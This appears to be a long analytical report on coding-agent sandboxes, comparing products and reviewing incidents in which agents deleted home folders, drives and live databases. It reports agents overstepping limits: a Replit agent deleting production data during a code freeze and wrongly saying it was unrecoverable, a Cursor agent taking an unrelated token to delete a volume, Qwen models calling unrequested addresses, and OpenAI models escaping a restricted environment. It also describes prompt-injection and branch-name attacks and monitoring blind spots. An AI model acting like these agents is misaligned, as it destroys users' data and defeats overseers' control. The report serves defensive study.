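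Codex's default sandbox would have prevented nearly all of Shumer's loss. Vaughan (2026) points out in *The Agentic Blast Radius* that the kernel would have blocked any deletion outside the workspace. But `rm` works through a folder item by item and continues after an error, so if the project was in the home folder, the command could still have deleted everything in the project except protected folders such as `.git`. Shumer could then have restored any code that git had recorded. A network block would have made no difference.

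Vaughan also writes that none of the deletions reported by mid-July happened with Codex's sandbox or approval prompts enabled. We would expect this if the sandbox works, but it's weak evidence because we don't know how many people used each mode.

OpenAI later changed Codex to check what a deletion would remove before running it, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026). The check should help people who stay in full-access mode.

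Claude Code had deleted home folders before this. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's diagnosis after a user lost most of the data on a Mac in December 2025. The agent had run `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, in which `~/` stands for the home folder. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes two more reports. In one, the user had left permission prompts on, but the permission system didn't detect that the command would expand into something destructive. In the other, Claude Code had mistakenly created a folder literally named `~`. When it tried to remove that folder with `rm -rf ~`, the shell replaced `~` with the path to the real home folder.

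Docker sells sandboxes, so it has an interest in such stories, but its examples show a weakness of approval prompts. A user who knew about the stray folder could reasonably have approved `rm -rf ~`. A workspace-only sandbox would have blocked the damage outside the project in all three cases, however the command was worded.

A similar accident happened on Windows on 27 November 2025, according to a single user known publicly as Tassos M. He asked Google's Antigravity to clear a project's cache, and it ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`, which deletes everything on the D: drive without asking for confirmation. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* records that his attempts to recover the data largely failed and that Google said it was investigating. The agent was in Turbo mode, according to TechRadar's *Google's Antigravity AI deleted a developer's drive and then apologized*. Notebookcheck explains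 that this mode lets the agent carry out tasks on its own, such as cleaning up folders.

A sandbox that confined the agent to its workspace would have protected the rest of the D: drive, provided the workspace was a folder and not the whole drive. But Google introduced Antigravity's terminal sandbox on macOS first, so this Windows user couldn't have got that protection from Antigravity itself.

Other people have described comparable losses in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. One user had switched off the sandbox by turning on full access, because Codex could create files in the sandbox only by running Python scripts. A day later, about 240 GB of data was gone. Another user asked Codex to delete unnecessary files from a project and lost about 700 GB from the C: drive. The posts are unverified, but the sandbox would have blocked deletions like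 these.

A later post in the thread describes files lost while the sandbox was on. On 22 September 2026, a friend of the poster installed the Codex app on a Mac, and everything in the Documents folder disappeared that day. The session log shows a sandbox that could write only to `~/Documents/Codex`, and it contains no command to delete anything else in Documents. The Trash also changed five seconds before the app started its first conversation, before the agent had run any command.

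The poster suspects the app rather than the agent. If that's right, the sandbox was irrelevant, because it confines the commands the model requests, not the program that starts them. This is one person's account of somebody else's computer, so it doesn't establish the cause. But it does show why a report of a loss "with the sandbox on" doesn't prove that the sandbox failed.

### When the boundary is in the wrong place

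In September 2026, a coding agent deleted about 48,000 live files in under two minutes while rebuilding a test environment. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent treated junctions, which are folder entries that point to other locations, as ordinary folders and followed them into the working files. It also damaged the project's git repository so badly that the developer couldn't recover the file history.

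*Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) identifies the agent as Claude Code and adds that the developer had told it to modify only the copy. It also notes that nobody has independently verified the account.

Whether a sandbox would have helped depends on which folder was the workspace. If it was only the test copy, a sandbox that checks a file's real location would have blocked the deletion of the live files outside it. But the developer had asked the agent to repair the software as a whole, so the workspace may well have included the live files. The sandbox would then have allowed the deletion, and the only protection would have been the instruction to leave the original alone. The developer also may not have been able to use a sandbox, because Claude Code can't sandbox commands on Windows without WSL2.

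### Deletions inside the workspace

In July 2025, the product manager Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI to rename a folder and move its contents into a new one. The agent couldn't rename the folder it was working in, and its command to create the new one failed. According to the AI Incident Database, it didn't notice this failure and went on to move the files. When the destination folder doesn't exist, a move command can rename each file to the folder's name instead, so each file overwrites the one before it. The database's *Incident 1178* records that the moves overwrote all but one of the files. The evidence is Gupta's own report.

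A workspace-only sandbox would have allowed the file moves if the new folder was meant to be inside the project. If the folder was meant to be next to the project, the sandbox would have blocked the moves, and the files would probably have stayed where they were. The agent's reply in anuraag2601's *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files* hints at the second possibility. The agent said that the moves had sent the files to an unknown location and that security constraints prevented it from searching outside the project. That reply is poor evidence, though, because the agent had just misunderstood what its commands did. A network block would not have helped in either case.

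A report from April 2026 is a clearer example of damage that a sandbox permits. Vaughan describes a Codex user whose agent was rewriting a project from Python into Go. The agent treated the rewrite as complete enough to clean up and requested an `rm -rf` command. The user had turned on auto-review, and the reviewing agent approved the command, which deleted the whole project.

A workspace-only sandbox would have allowed this, because it can't check whether a rewrite is finished. Codex's protection for `.git` might have saved the Git history, unless the approval let the command run outside the sandbox.

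The same problem affects documents. On 4 November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages in some old lecture notes. When he came back from lunch, he found that Claude had deleted his autumn syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. Cross reports that Baude recovered everything from Dropbox, which keeps earlier versions of files.

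It isn't publicly known which program Baude used, so it's unclear which limits were on. If he had given Claude one folder with all his teaching material, a workspace-only sandbox would have let it delete any of the files. Giving Claude access to only the old notes would have protected the rest. If he was using Claude Cowork, its option to allow writing but not deletion would have stopped a simple delete command.

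### Damage to live services

The sandbox can control the computer that holds the workspace files, but agents can also damage databases and cloud services elsewhere by using a password or token that the service accepts.

In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a platform for building software with AI, deleted a customer's live database. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that this happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. The customer, Jason Lemkin, had told the agent not to touch anything. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the main facts. According to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, he wrote that the agent had deleted production data while working in development, and that this "should never be possible".

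A limit on which files the agent could write wouldn't have protected the database. Blocking the whole network might have, if the database was on another machine, but the software under development couldn't have used the database either, and an allowlist would have had to include the database. The setup lacked a boundary between development and the live service, which Replit was in a better position to supply than Lemkin. The blogger Vanlightly recounts that the agent told Lemkin the data was gone for good, but he tried a rollback anyway and recovered it.

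The outcome is different for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026, a Cursor agent running one of Anthropic's Claude Opus models was working in the company's test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It looked for another token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. The founder, quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, explained that the company had created the token to add and remove web domains through Railway, its hosting provider, and didn't know it could also delete stored data.

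The agent then sent Railway a single `curl` request to delete a storage volume. Abdelwahab's post on Railway's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, shows the command. The volume held the live database, and deleting it also deleted the backups. The founder said the whole sequence took about nine seconds.

A workspace-only sandbox wouldn't have stopped the deletion, because the token was readable and the request didn't change any local file. A network block would have stopped it, because `curl` couldn't have reached Railway. An allowlist would have worked only if it left out Railway's address, and a company that managed its domains through Railway might have included it. The proxy would then have allowed requests to delete the database as well as requests to add a domain. PocketOS could also have prevented the deletion by keeping the token where the agent couldn't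 access it, and Railway could have prevented it by offering a token that worked only for domains.

Early accounts said that PocketOS had lost some recent data for good, but Railway later recovered the critical files (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*). Railway also now lets customers undo a deletion for 48 hours, even if a program requested it. This protects customers whose agents run without a sandbox.

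Software engineer Bruno Lemos lost a production database to GPT-5.6 within days of Shumer's accident. In a screenshot described by eWeek, the model wrote that it had "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests", which cleared the tables. Lemos was also using full-access mode, according to *Directory Change Triggered Failure*, a news report on the two cases. Codex's default settings would probably have stopped the tests, because those settings block the network and a production database usually runs on another machine. Tests like these can run against a local database, so blocking the network need not have interfered with the work, unlike at Replit.

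Other agents do damage with access they need for their jobs. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a Swedish production server and deleted a finished season of a competition show. The backup system had failed, so the producers had to edit the season again from the raw footage. The account comes from a newspaper's unnamed sources, and the broadcaster, TV4, attributed the loss to "the human factor", not AI. If the agent's job was to manage files on that server, a sandbox that let it do the job would also have let it delete the season.

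Halamish and Tokarev describe a similar problem at Amazon's cloud division. While troubleshooting, an internal coding agent called Kiro deleted and recreated part of a live environment, causing an outage of roughly 13 hours in a cost-analysis system. An agent needs a connection to a live environment to repair it, so a complete network block would have prevented the repair work as well as the accident.

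### Secrets and data that left the machine

Theft is easier to miss than accidental deletion, so some of the best evidence comes from flaws that researchers found before any known attack. In March 2026, the security company BeyondTrust described such a flaw in OpenAI's Codex. An attacker with access to a GitHub project could hide a shell command in the name of a branch, a separate line of changes to the project. When another user's Codex worked on that branch, the shell ran the command, which could steal the user's GitHub token. OpenAI has fixed the flaw, according to TechRadar's *Security experts discover critical flaw in OpenAI's Codex*.

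This differs from an ordinary prompt injection because the model didn't have to follow the planted text. The container didn't help much because the token was inside it. A network block would have kept the token from leaving, but only if it was active when the command ran. Codex has to fetch a branch before the agent starts its offline work, so the network may still have been open then. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), OpenAI's remedies included better input checks, less exposure of tokens in its containers, and tokens with fewer permissions and shorter lifetimes.

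Another flaw in Codex did depend on the model following planted instructions, and the file limits matter most in this case. MITRE's *CVE-2026-19591*, an entry in the public register of security flaws, describes a project prepared by an attacker. If a user opened the project and Codex followed its instructions, Codex could use a git command to write files without asking for approval. That command might change Codex's own settings. If Codex later loaded the changed settings, it could start the attacker's MCP server with all the user's rights, allowing the server to read, change or delete the user's files.

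According to MITRE, Codex's default file sandbox on macOS and Linux can prevent writes outside the permitted locations. That would stop the attack before the server started. Blocking the original command's network access wouldn't stop it, because that command doesn't need a connection and a program running outside the sandbox would carry out the theft later.

Network limits matter more for a flaw in Gemini CLI that Google fixed in July 2025. The tool didn't check commands properly, so an attacker could make it send out data without the user noticing, according to the OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025). A network block would have stopped the data from leaving. But turning on Gemini CLI's sandbox alone might not have protected a Mac user, because the sandbox's default profile leaves the network open.

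The reports about Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 models come closest to a real comparison between agents with and without a network block. As far as anyone knows, no attacker was involved. On 26 October 2026, the AI company Cohere published a record of a test in which it asked one of these models to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The agent instead checked which file-transfer tools were available and tried to upload a short test text to a storage address on Alibaba's cloud service. The upload failed because Cohere's sandbox had no outside connection. InsiderLLM's *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out* reports that Cohere saw this kind of behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 of its calls to the model.

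People who ran Qwen models on their own computers had already seen agents request Alibaba addresses that nobody had given them. One user counted 16 such requests in a single session, and someone who built a tool to block them recorded 367 attempts. In another project, an agent requested 11 made-up addresses of the same kind through a tool for displaying web pages. That project's developer, who didn't name the model, checked all 11 and found no secrets, though one contained a fragment of the file the agent was working on.

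The cause is unknown. Cohere says it can't tell whether the models learned the addresses from records of Alibaba's own agents during training or somebody planted the behaviour deliberately. Cohere sells competing models, so it has a commercial reason to raise the more alarming possibility. A network block would stop these requests in either case, but it would have to cover the tool for displaying web pages as well as shell commands, because the requests in the last example came from that tool.

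### The pattern across eight cases

The table shows the result for eight of these cases. The last column shows whether somebody had already given the agent the access it used to do the damage.

| Case | Evidence | Would a workspace-only sandbox have stopped it? | Would a network block have stopped it? | Had somebody already granted the access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shumer's home folder, July 2026 | User's report; OpenAI confirmed the type of fault | Yes, except in the project itself | No | Yes, through full-access mode |
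| Antigravity and the D: drive, November 2025 | One user's report | Yes, unless the workspace was the whole drive | No | Yes, through Turbo mode |
| Gemini CLI file loss, July 2025 | One user's report | Only if the new folder was outside the workspace | No | Yes, for the project's files |
| Codex project rewrite, April 2026 | One user's report | No | No | Yes, for the project's files |
| Replit database, July 2025 | Replit's chief executive confirmed it | No | Only by cutting off a database that the software needed | Yes, through Replit's design |
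| PocketOS database, April 2026 | The founder and Railway both described it | No | Yes, unless the allowlist included Railway | Not knowingly; the token was in a readable file |
| Codex branch names, March 2026 | Researchers' finding; OpenAI fixed it | No | Only if it was on when the command ran | Yes, the token was in the container |
| Qwen's invented addresses, autumn 2026 | Cohere's record and users' logs | No | Yes, and it did at Cohere | Yes for home users, no at Cohere |

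A workspace-only sandbox clearly helps in two of the eight cases, both deletions far outside the project. A network block helps with PocketOS and Qwen, where the agent contacted a service its task didn't require. Neither limit offers much protection when an agent misuses files or a database it needs for its work.

In most of these cases, somebody had already granted the harmful access, but a default sandbox could still have prevented some of the harm. Shumer's cleanup task didn't need permission to delete his whole home folder. The default setting would have withheld that permission, but he was using full-access mode, which grants everything at once. Lemkin's agent, by contrast, was connected to a database that the software used, so a sandbox strict enough to protect the data would have broken the software. Lemkin recovered his data through a rollback, and Baude recovered his files from a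 service that kept old versions Claude hadn't deleted.

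## What stays exposed when the sandbox is on?

The usual sandbox confines shell commands, but a coding agent can also open files, fetch web pages and call other programs without using the shell. The operating system may not limit these other tools at all, even if the user never loosens the sandbox. The sandbox also has to allow some risky actions, such as changes to the user's project, and the software around it can have faults.

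### Tools that run outside the sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands, and Anthropic lists many things it leaves out. Claude reads and edits files and looks up web pages with built-in tools, which follow the harness's permission rules instead of the sandbox's limits.

Suppose Ana wants to hide a folder of customer records from Claude, so she adds it to `denyRead`, the sandbox's list of unreadable paths. Claude then can't print a record with a shell command. But `denyRead` doesn't apply to Claude's Read tool, which can still open the file unless Ana also adds a permission rule that forbids it. Similarly, her list of approved domains limits `npm` but not WebFetch, the tool that retrieves web pages.

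Several other kinds of program start with all of Ana's rights, including local MCP servers, language servers (which check code while somebody edits it) and Claude Code's hooks (commands that the harness runs automatically at set points). Ana may have installed much of this software herself and would run it unconfined anyway. The agent adds risk because it can send requests to an MCP server and edit the files that a language server reads.

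Some shell commands run outside the sandbox even when it is on. Commands that a user types into Claude Code run unsandboxed in most sessions, and so do commands on the user's exclusion list. Claude can also ask to run a command outside the sandbox, but strict sandbox mode removes that option.

In its recommended mode, Cursor sandboxes shell commands when it can. Requests to MCP servers and web pages go to a classifier, a small model that decides whether to allow them, unless the user has put them on an allowlist. If the sandbox makes a command fail, the agent can rerun it outside the sandbox, and the classifier reviews the rerun. Cursor warns that the classifier sometimes allows actions it should block and blocks actions it should allow. Users who prefer fixed rules can turn on sandboxing in Allowlist mode, which doesn't use the classifier.

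Cursor also has a setting that would solve Ana's problem with the customer records. Since 1 October 2026, users have been able to set read access to "Workspace", which limits both the agent's own file tools and sandboxed commands. By default, both can still read files elsewhere on the computer. If Ana allows `~/notes/*.md`, the file tools can read only the matching files, but sandboxed commands can read everything in `~/notes`.

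Zed sandboxes its terminal tool and its web-fetching tool, so a list of approved hosts applies to both. The sandbox does not cover language servers, extensions, the built-in git client or the user's ordinary terminal tabs. It also does not cover other companies' agents running inside Zed, which have to supply their own sandbox.

Bolin uses an MCP server as an example for the `codex sandbox` command, which suggests that Codex doesn't confine such servers automatically. If a command needs to run outside the sandbox, OpenAI recommends writing a rule for it, which is often safer than widening access for every command. A rule can allow or forbid commands with a given prefix, or make Codex ask before running them.

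| Product | What the sandbox covers | Main gaps | Ways to narrow them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Shell commands | File and web tools, MCP servers, hooks | Matching permission rules; strict sandbox mode |
| Codex | Shell commands | Apparently MCP servers | Start the server with `codex sandbox` |
| Cursor | Shell commands, when possible | MCP and web requests, reruns of failed commands | Workspace read access; Allowlist mode with sandboxing |
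| Zed | Terminal and web-fetching tools | Language servers, git client, other companies' agents | Turn off language servers that run project code; use the other agent's own sandbox |

Running the whole agent in a container or virtual machine closes most of these gaps at once.

### Project files that run later

An agent has to edit the workspace to be useful, so the sandbox can't stop it from putting harmful code there. The code stays confined as long as only the agent's sandboxed commands run it. If Ana or one of her other programs runs it later, the sandbox's limits no longer apply.

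Zed warns about project code that a language server runs automatically, build scripts that the user runs in an ordinary terminal, and git settings stored outside the protected `.git` folder. It suggests turning off language servers that run code from the project, and using a terminal prompt that shows git's status without starting programs chosen by the project. It also advises users to review the agent's changes before committing them. That may be too late for build scripts, because Ana would probably build and test the shop before committing. She would be safer reading the changes before running them outside the sandbox, or running them in a container.

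When Zed creates a sandbox on Linux, it decides which paths to protect. If a project doesn't use git yet, there is no `.git` folder to protect, and the agent could create one with its own settings. Setting up git before starting the agent should prevent this.

Text can also cause harm in later sessions. Anthropic warns that a planted instruction may end up in a file the agent loads at the start of every session, such as `CLAUDE.md`, or in the saved state of an agent that runs on a schedule. The agent would then read the instruction each time, even long after the web page or bug report it came from was gone. Using a temporary container doesn't remove the instruction if the file is in a mounted workspace. Anthropic expects that products will increasingly need to check these files and saved state when a session starts. Until then, Ana can review changes to instruction files as carefully as changes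 to code.

### Secrets that the agent can read

In an Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked a colleague into running a malicious prompt, and Claude sent out the cloud credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. The model's safeguards are meant to catch actions the user didn't want, but here the user had supplied the instructions. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment could reliably stop such a theft, either by blocking the upload or by keeping the credentials out of reach.

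The second approach usually requires some setup. In Claude Code, Ana can list her credential files under the `credentials` setting as well as under `denyRead`. A separate option, `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB`, helps keep secrets out of the environment variables that commands inherit. Cursor users can choose Workspace read access. None of Zed's five listed sandbox permissions hides files from terminal commands, so its users have to rely on the network block or keep secrets off the computer.

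Some keys have to be inside the sandbox for the agent to work. When developers connect their own computing environment to OpenAI's agent service, OpenAI warns that any code the agent writes can read the environment's key. OpenAI limits the damage by allowing that key only to connect environments. Developers should keep their more powerful application key outside the sandbox, leave keys out of source code and logs, and replace keys when necessary.

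### Services that the agent may use

If the sandbox lets an agent reach a service, the agent can do anything there that its credentials permit, as Anthropic learned from Claude Cowork. The fix is therefore often to limit what the agent can do at the service itself. Anthropic says companies can use an agent much more widely if it can read a database but not change live data. Ana could similarly give her agent a key for the payment company's test service, which can't charge real customers.

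A user can inspect a local MCP server and stay on a version they trust, but the operator of a remote server can change it after the user has approved it. Anthropic continually reviews the tools in its own directory. It advises treating any others as untrusted and trying them first with fake data, in an environment where a malicious tool could do little harm.

A trustworthy tool can still return untrustworthy text, such as a project description in which somebody has planted instructions. Claude Code and Cowork route tool calls through proxies that can inspect the results before the model reads them. Anthropic acknowledges that these checks add delay and miss some attacks.

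The sandbox's network rules may not apply to remote tools. In OpenAI's agent service, some MCP servers connect from the developer's environment, while remote ones connect from OpenAI's own systems, so blocking the environment's internet access would affect only the first group. To cut off a remote server, the developer would have to remove it from the agent's tools.

### Settings that take effect too early

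A project can include settings for the agent so that everyone on a team works the same way. Those settings may name commands for the harness to run automatically, so settings in a stranger's project are as risky as any program from a stranger.

Claude Code's three early flaws arose because it processed material from a project before prompting the user to confirm that they trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed them by making the prompt come first.

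Claude Code's hooks run outside the sandbox, so turning it on wouldn't have reliably fixed the problem. Anthropic advises other developers to treat accepting connections from the same computer, opening a project and loading its settings as cautiously as a request from the internet.

The fix still relies on the user's judgement. If Ana clicks "trust" without looking, the project's settings still take effect, slightly later than before. Opening unfamiliar projects in a container or virtual machine would limit the damage.

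Settings can also change the sandbox. In Cursor, a project's `sandbox.json` takes priority over the user's own file, so a stranger's project might have looser network or file rules than Ana chose. She should read that file before starting the agent. Neither file can weaken Cursor's built-in protections or the rules a company's administrators set.

### Computers without a working sandbox

A sandbox can be turned on in the settings and still not confine anything. On Windows, running Claude Code inside WSL2 fixes this. A company that relies on the sandbox also needs the setting that makes Claude Code exit when the sandbox can't start.

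Without WSL, Zed runs commands in the ordinary Windows shell. On Linux without a working copy of bubblewrap, Zed puts its warning in the command's output, so it may come too late. Users can avoid this by installing and testing bubblewrap before they start the agent.

Even with WSL, Zed gives a weaker guarantee for projects stored on the Windows drive. It can't ensure that a path keeps pointing to the same file while the sandbox is running, so a command might write somewhere the user hadn't approved. Zed's developers couldn't exploit this in their tests and consider it difficult, but they found no documentation that ruled it out. They don't have the same concern about files in WSL's own Linux file system, so keeping the project there should avoid the problem.

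Zed's network limits are also coarser under WSL, where a command can have either full internet access or none. Ana can't approve only `registry.npmjs.org`, but she could install the packages herself and keep the agent offline.

### Failures in newer components

Anthropic concludes that "the weakest layer is the one you built yourself". The flaw that let files leave Claude Cowork was in a proxy Anthropic had written, while gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors in its products have been dependable.

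This is one company's experience, and well-known isolation software also has flaws, as the four escapes from runc show. But the explanation is plausible, since a new proxy may have been examined only by its developers. The flaws in how Claude Code handled project settings also fit the pattern, because they were in Anthropic's harness.

The Cowork repair added another custom component, a second proxy. Developers who use established software for the main boundary therefore still have to write new code around it. They can keep that code small and review it most closely.

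### Activity hidden from security staff

Isolation can also make an agent harder to monitor. Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on staff computers to look for signs of an attack. When companies evaluated Claude Cowork, their security teams asked why they couldn't use this software to monitor what the agent was doing. Anthropic explained that the virtual machine isolating Claude also kept the security software out. From outside the virtual machine, everything Cowork did looked like a single process.

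This could be a serious problem for a bank or hospital that must monitor every staff computer. If code in the virtual machine started copying files from the mounted folder, the usual software might not recognise it as an attack. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but admits that this isn't the same as live monitoring. It advises other developers to discuss the issue with customers early.

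OpenAI collects similar records from Codex on its staff's computers. The logs show which MCP servers people use and how often the network sandbox blocks a request or prompts for approval. OpenAI says companies can send these logs to the central systems where they already keep security records. At OpenAI, an AI agent separates expected behaviour and harmless mistakes from activity that may need a response, and the security team reviews its analysis.

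Such logs help most when something looks unusual. Anthropic warns that if planted text leads an agent to send data through a service it is allowed to use, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect what tools return before the model acts on it.

### OpenAI's changes after July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation got out of a restricted environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident that month. The resulting changes apply to OpenAI's research systems, not to Codex on customers' computers, but they address similar weaknesses on a larger scale.

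OpenAI paused research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August 2026, describes the new requirements. Code written by a model now needs a stronger sandbox, as does any software that a model's output might compromise. OpenAI designed the network controls so that taking over one program or service wouldn't be enough to reach the internet. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable, cut back permanent access rights and began using its own models to test the boundaries.

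Before the incident, OpenAI hadn't monitored every training run and evaluation that used tools. In August, it made monitoring compulsory for all such work with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

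In a second, smaller failure on 20 September, a configuration fault gave a research model limited internet access. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the monitoring system detected the access within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. But OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work, much longer than its August rule seems to allow. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

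On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any further reinforcement learning on the most advanced ("frontier") models. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. In October, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training.

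OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, brings these measures together. Frontier training now runs with no live internet access. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI puts a sandbox inside a virtual machine and surrounds the whole computing cluster with a network boundary. Teams of its strongest models keep trying to get through these barriers. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system automatically stops the job and alerts security staff.

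OpenAI also built a central control system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. It cuts off the model itself, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. If the control system fails, the output also stops, following the principle of fail-safe defaults.

These strict limits apply only during research. Once a model passes tests of its behaviour and of how easily OpenAI can monitor it, OpenAI lets staff use it for ordinary work before its public release. In this work, it can access the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. OpenAI then relies less on isolation and more on training, classifiers and monitoring, and it generally requires staff who use Codex to have a second agent review risky actions.

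## What do the limits break, and how do users get around them?

Vendors added sandboxes partly so that agents would interrupt people less often, and by their own figures this worked. But some ordinary commands fail inside a sandbox, and users who keep running into failures have several easy ways to loosen or remove the limits.

### Two figures for fewer interruptions

When Anthropic announced Claude Code's sandbox in October 2025, it reported that the sandbox had reduced approval prompts by 84% in use by its own staff. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Cursor enhances agent security with sandboxing on macOS, Linux, Windows* (2026) reports that Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones.

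Anthropic's 84% reduction and Cursor's 40% reduction aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic counted approval prompts and Cursor counted how often agents stopped. The starting points probably differed too. Without a sandbox, Claude Code asks before running most commands, whereas Cursor's users could already list commands that the agent could run without asking. If Claude Code had asked a user for approval 100 times a day and Cursor 25 times, these reductions would leave 16 prompts from Claude Code and 15 from Cursor. Anthropic's staff also presumably know Claude Code better than most customers do, and can adjust its settings when something fails.

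Neither figure measures how much work gets done. If a command fails in the sandbox and the agent spends ten minutes trying alternatives, Ana may see no prompt, so the prompt count would still look good.

Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of prompts, so a prompt rarely changed what happened. These users weren't necessarily careless, since most requests are probably harmless and right to approve. Experienced users let actions through automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic concludes that they tend to step in when the agent goes off track instead of checking each step, which works only if they notice in time.

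### Why ordinary commands fail

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the company's own sandbox "safe but high-maintenance" because users have to configure each new capability. Apache Magpie, an open-source project that runs Claude Code in a sandbox, gives examples of this maintenance in *Sandbox troubleshooting*, a guide to the failures its developers have met. Some of these failures come from Magpie's own rules, which are stricter than Anthropic's defaults and hide most of the home folder from commands.

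Installing a package can fail because the registry isn't on the allowlist, or because the package manager can't write to its download cache, which is usually in the home folder and therefore outside the workspace. If Ana approves `registry.npmjs.org`, `npm install` may still fail when npm tries to write to its cache. Anthropic lists npm as a command that may need an extra writable folder, along with kubectl and terraform, two tools for managing servers. Limits on reading cause similar failures. Under Magpie's rules, the shell may report that it can't find `uv`, a Python package manager, because `uv` is in a hidden part of the home folder.

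Docker's *A New Approach for Coding Agent Safety* argues that agents in operating-system sandboxes constantly need access to the host for basic tasks, such as installing packages and running code. Docker sells a competing kind of sandbox. The complaint seems overstated for projects whose packages are already installed, since an agent can often edit and test their code without leaving the workspace.

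Tests that call outside services may fail, depending on how the program connects. Ana's shop can contact the payment company's test service over HTTPS once she approves the host. Most database drivers don't use the proxy, so approving the host doesn't let them connect. Databases on Ana's own computer can be unreachable too. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox gives each command a separate network where `localhost` refers to the sandbox itself, so a test can't reach the shop's database at that address.

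Many web tests start a small server and then request a page from it. According to Magpie, recent versions of Claude Code's sandbox don't let a command listen for connections unless the user turns on the `allowLocalBinding` setting. Even then, the test's request to its own server may go through the proxy, which rejects it because `127.0.0.1`, the computer's address for itself, isn't on the allowlist. The test software may report that the address is already in use, so Ana could waste time looking for another program on the port.

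Other programs fail because they rely on a service outside the sandbox. Some developers sign their commits to prove who made them, using a key held by a background program called an SSH agent (unrelated to AI agents). If the sandbox blocks the connection to that program, git can report that the private key doesn't exist. On a Mac, GitHub's command-line tool, `gh`, relies on macOS services to check a website's certificate and supply the user's saved login. The sandbox blocks both services, so `gh` reports a certificate error or sends the request without a login, although the same command works in an ordinary terminal.

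Docker is harder to accommodate, because Magpie treats access to Docker's background service as unrestricted access to the host. Magpie's developers wrote a gateway, a program outside the sandbox that checks each request and refuses, for example, to start a container that includes the user's `~/.ssh` folder. But some legitimate tools can't work through the gateway, such as `breeze`, which Apache Airflow developers use. It builds containers through a data stream that the gateway can't inspect, and it tries to pass Docker's own connection into a container. Magpie instructs the agent to stop and report the refusal, so the user can decide whether to run the tool from an ordinary terminal.

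On some computers, the sandbox can't start. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, bubblewrap normally needs an exception to the system's restriction on namespaces. Adding one requires administrator rights, which a developer on a company server may not have. In May 2026, users on Cursor's forum reported problems with the same Ubuntu restriction and broken domain-name lookups in the sandbox. In another report, zsh, the standard Mac shell, tried to read hardware details that the sandbox didn't allow on macOS 26.

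On Windows without WSL2, Claude Code would by default run Ana's tests unsandboxed, so they would pass, but she would lose the sandbox's protection.

Most of the failures have a fairly narrow fix, but each fix gives sandboxed commands something more to work with:

| What fails | A narrow fix | What the fix exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Writing to a package cache | Allow writing to that folder | Cached packages that other projects may use |
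| Downloading packages | Add the registry to the allowlist | Everything else the registry lets a program do |
| Tests with their own server | Allow local binding and add `localhost` | Other services on the same computer |
| Signing commits on a Mac | Allow the SSH agent's socket | Signatures made with the user's key |
| Signing commits on Linux | Allow all Unix-domain sockets | Every such socket that the sandbox can see |
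| A database client that ignores the proxy | Run that client outside the sandbox | Everything the client can do with the user's rights |
| Starting containers | Use a gateway that checks requests | Folders that the gateway permits |

Users need some knowledge to find the right fix, because the error message often points to the wrong cause. When Claude Code's proxy refuses a connection, the model gets a result that includes the blocked host, but the error is less clear when git can't reach the SSH agent, so the model may try to repair a working key. In *Deep dive on sandbox*, a thread on Cursor's forum, one user complains that sandbox failures confuse the model and that it always ends up requesting approval anyway.

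### Turning the sandbox off

The quickest way to stop the failures these limits cause is to switch to full-access mode. Codex users on Windows had little alternative before OpenAI built a sandbox for them. People who have a sandbox also turn it off, and one Codex user lost about 240 GB of data a day after doing so.

There seems to be no reliable public figure for how many people use full-access mode. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that 80 involved actions the user had set the agent to approve automatically. It explains that some users accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. But people write reports when something goes wrong, so the 80 cases can't show what share of all users work this way. Automatic approval also doesn't always mean full access, because some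 products can combine it with a sandbox.

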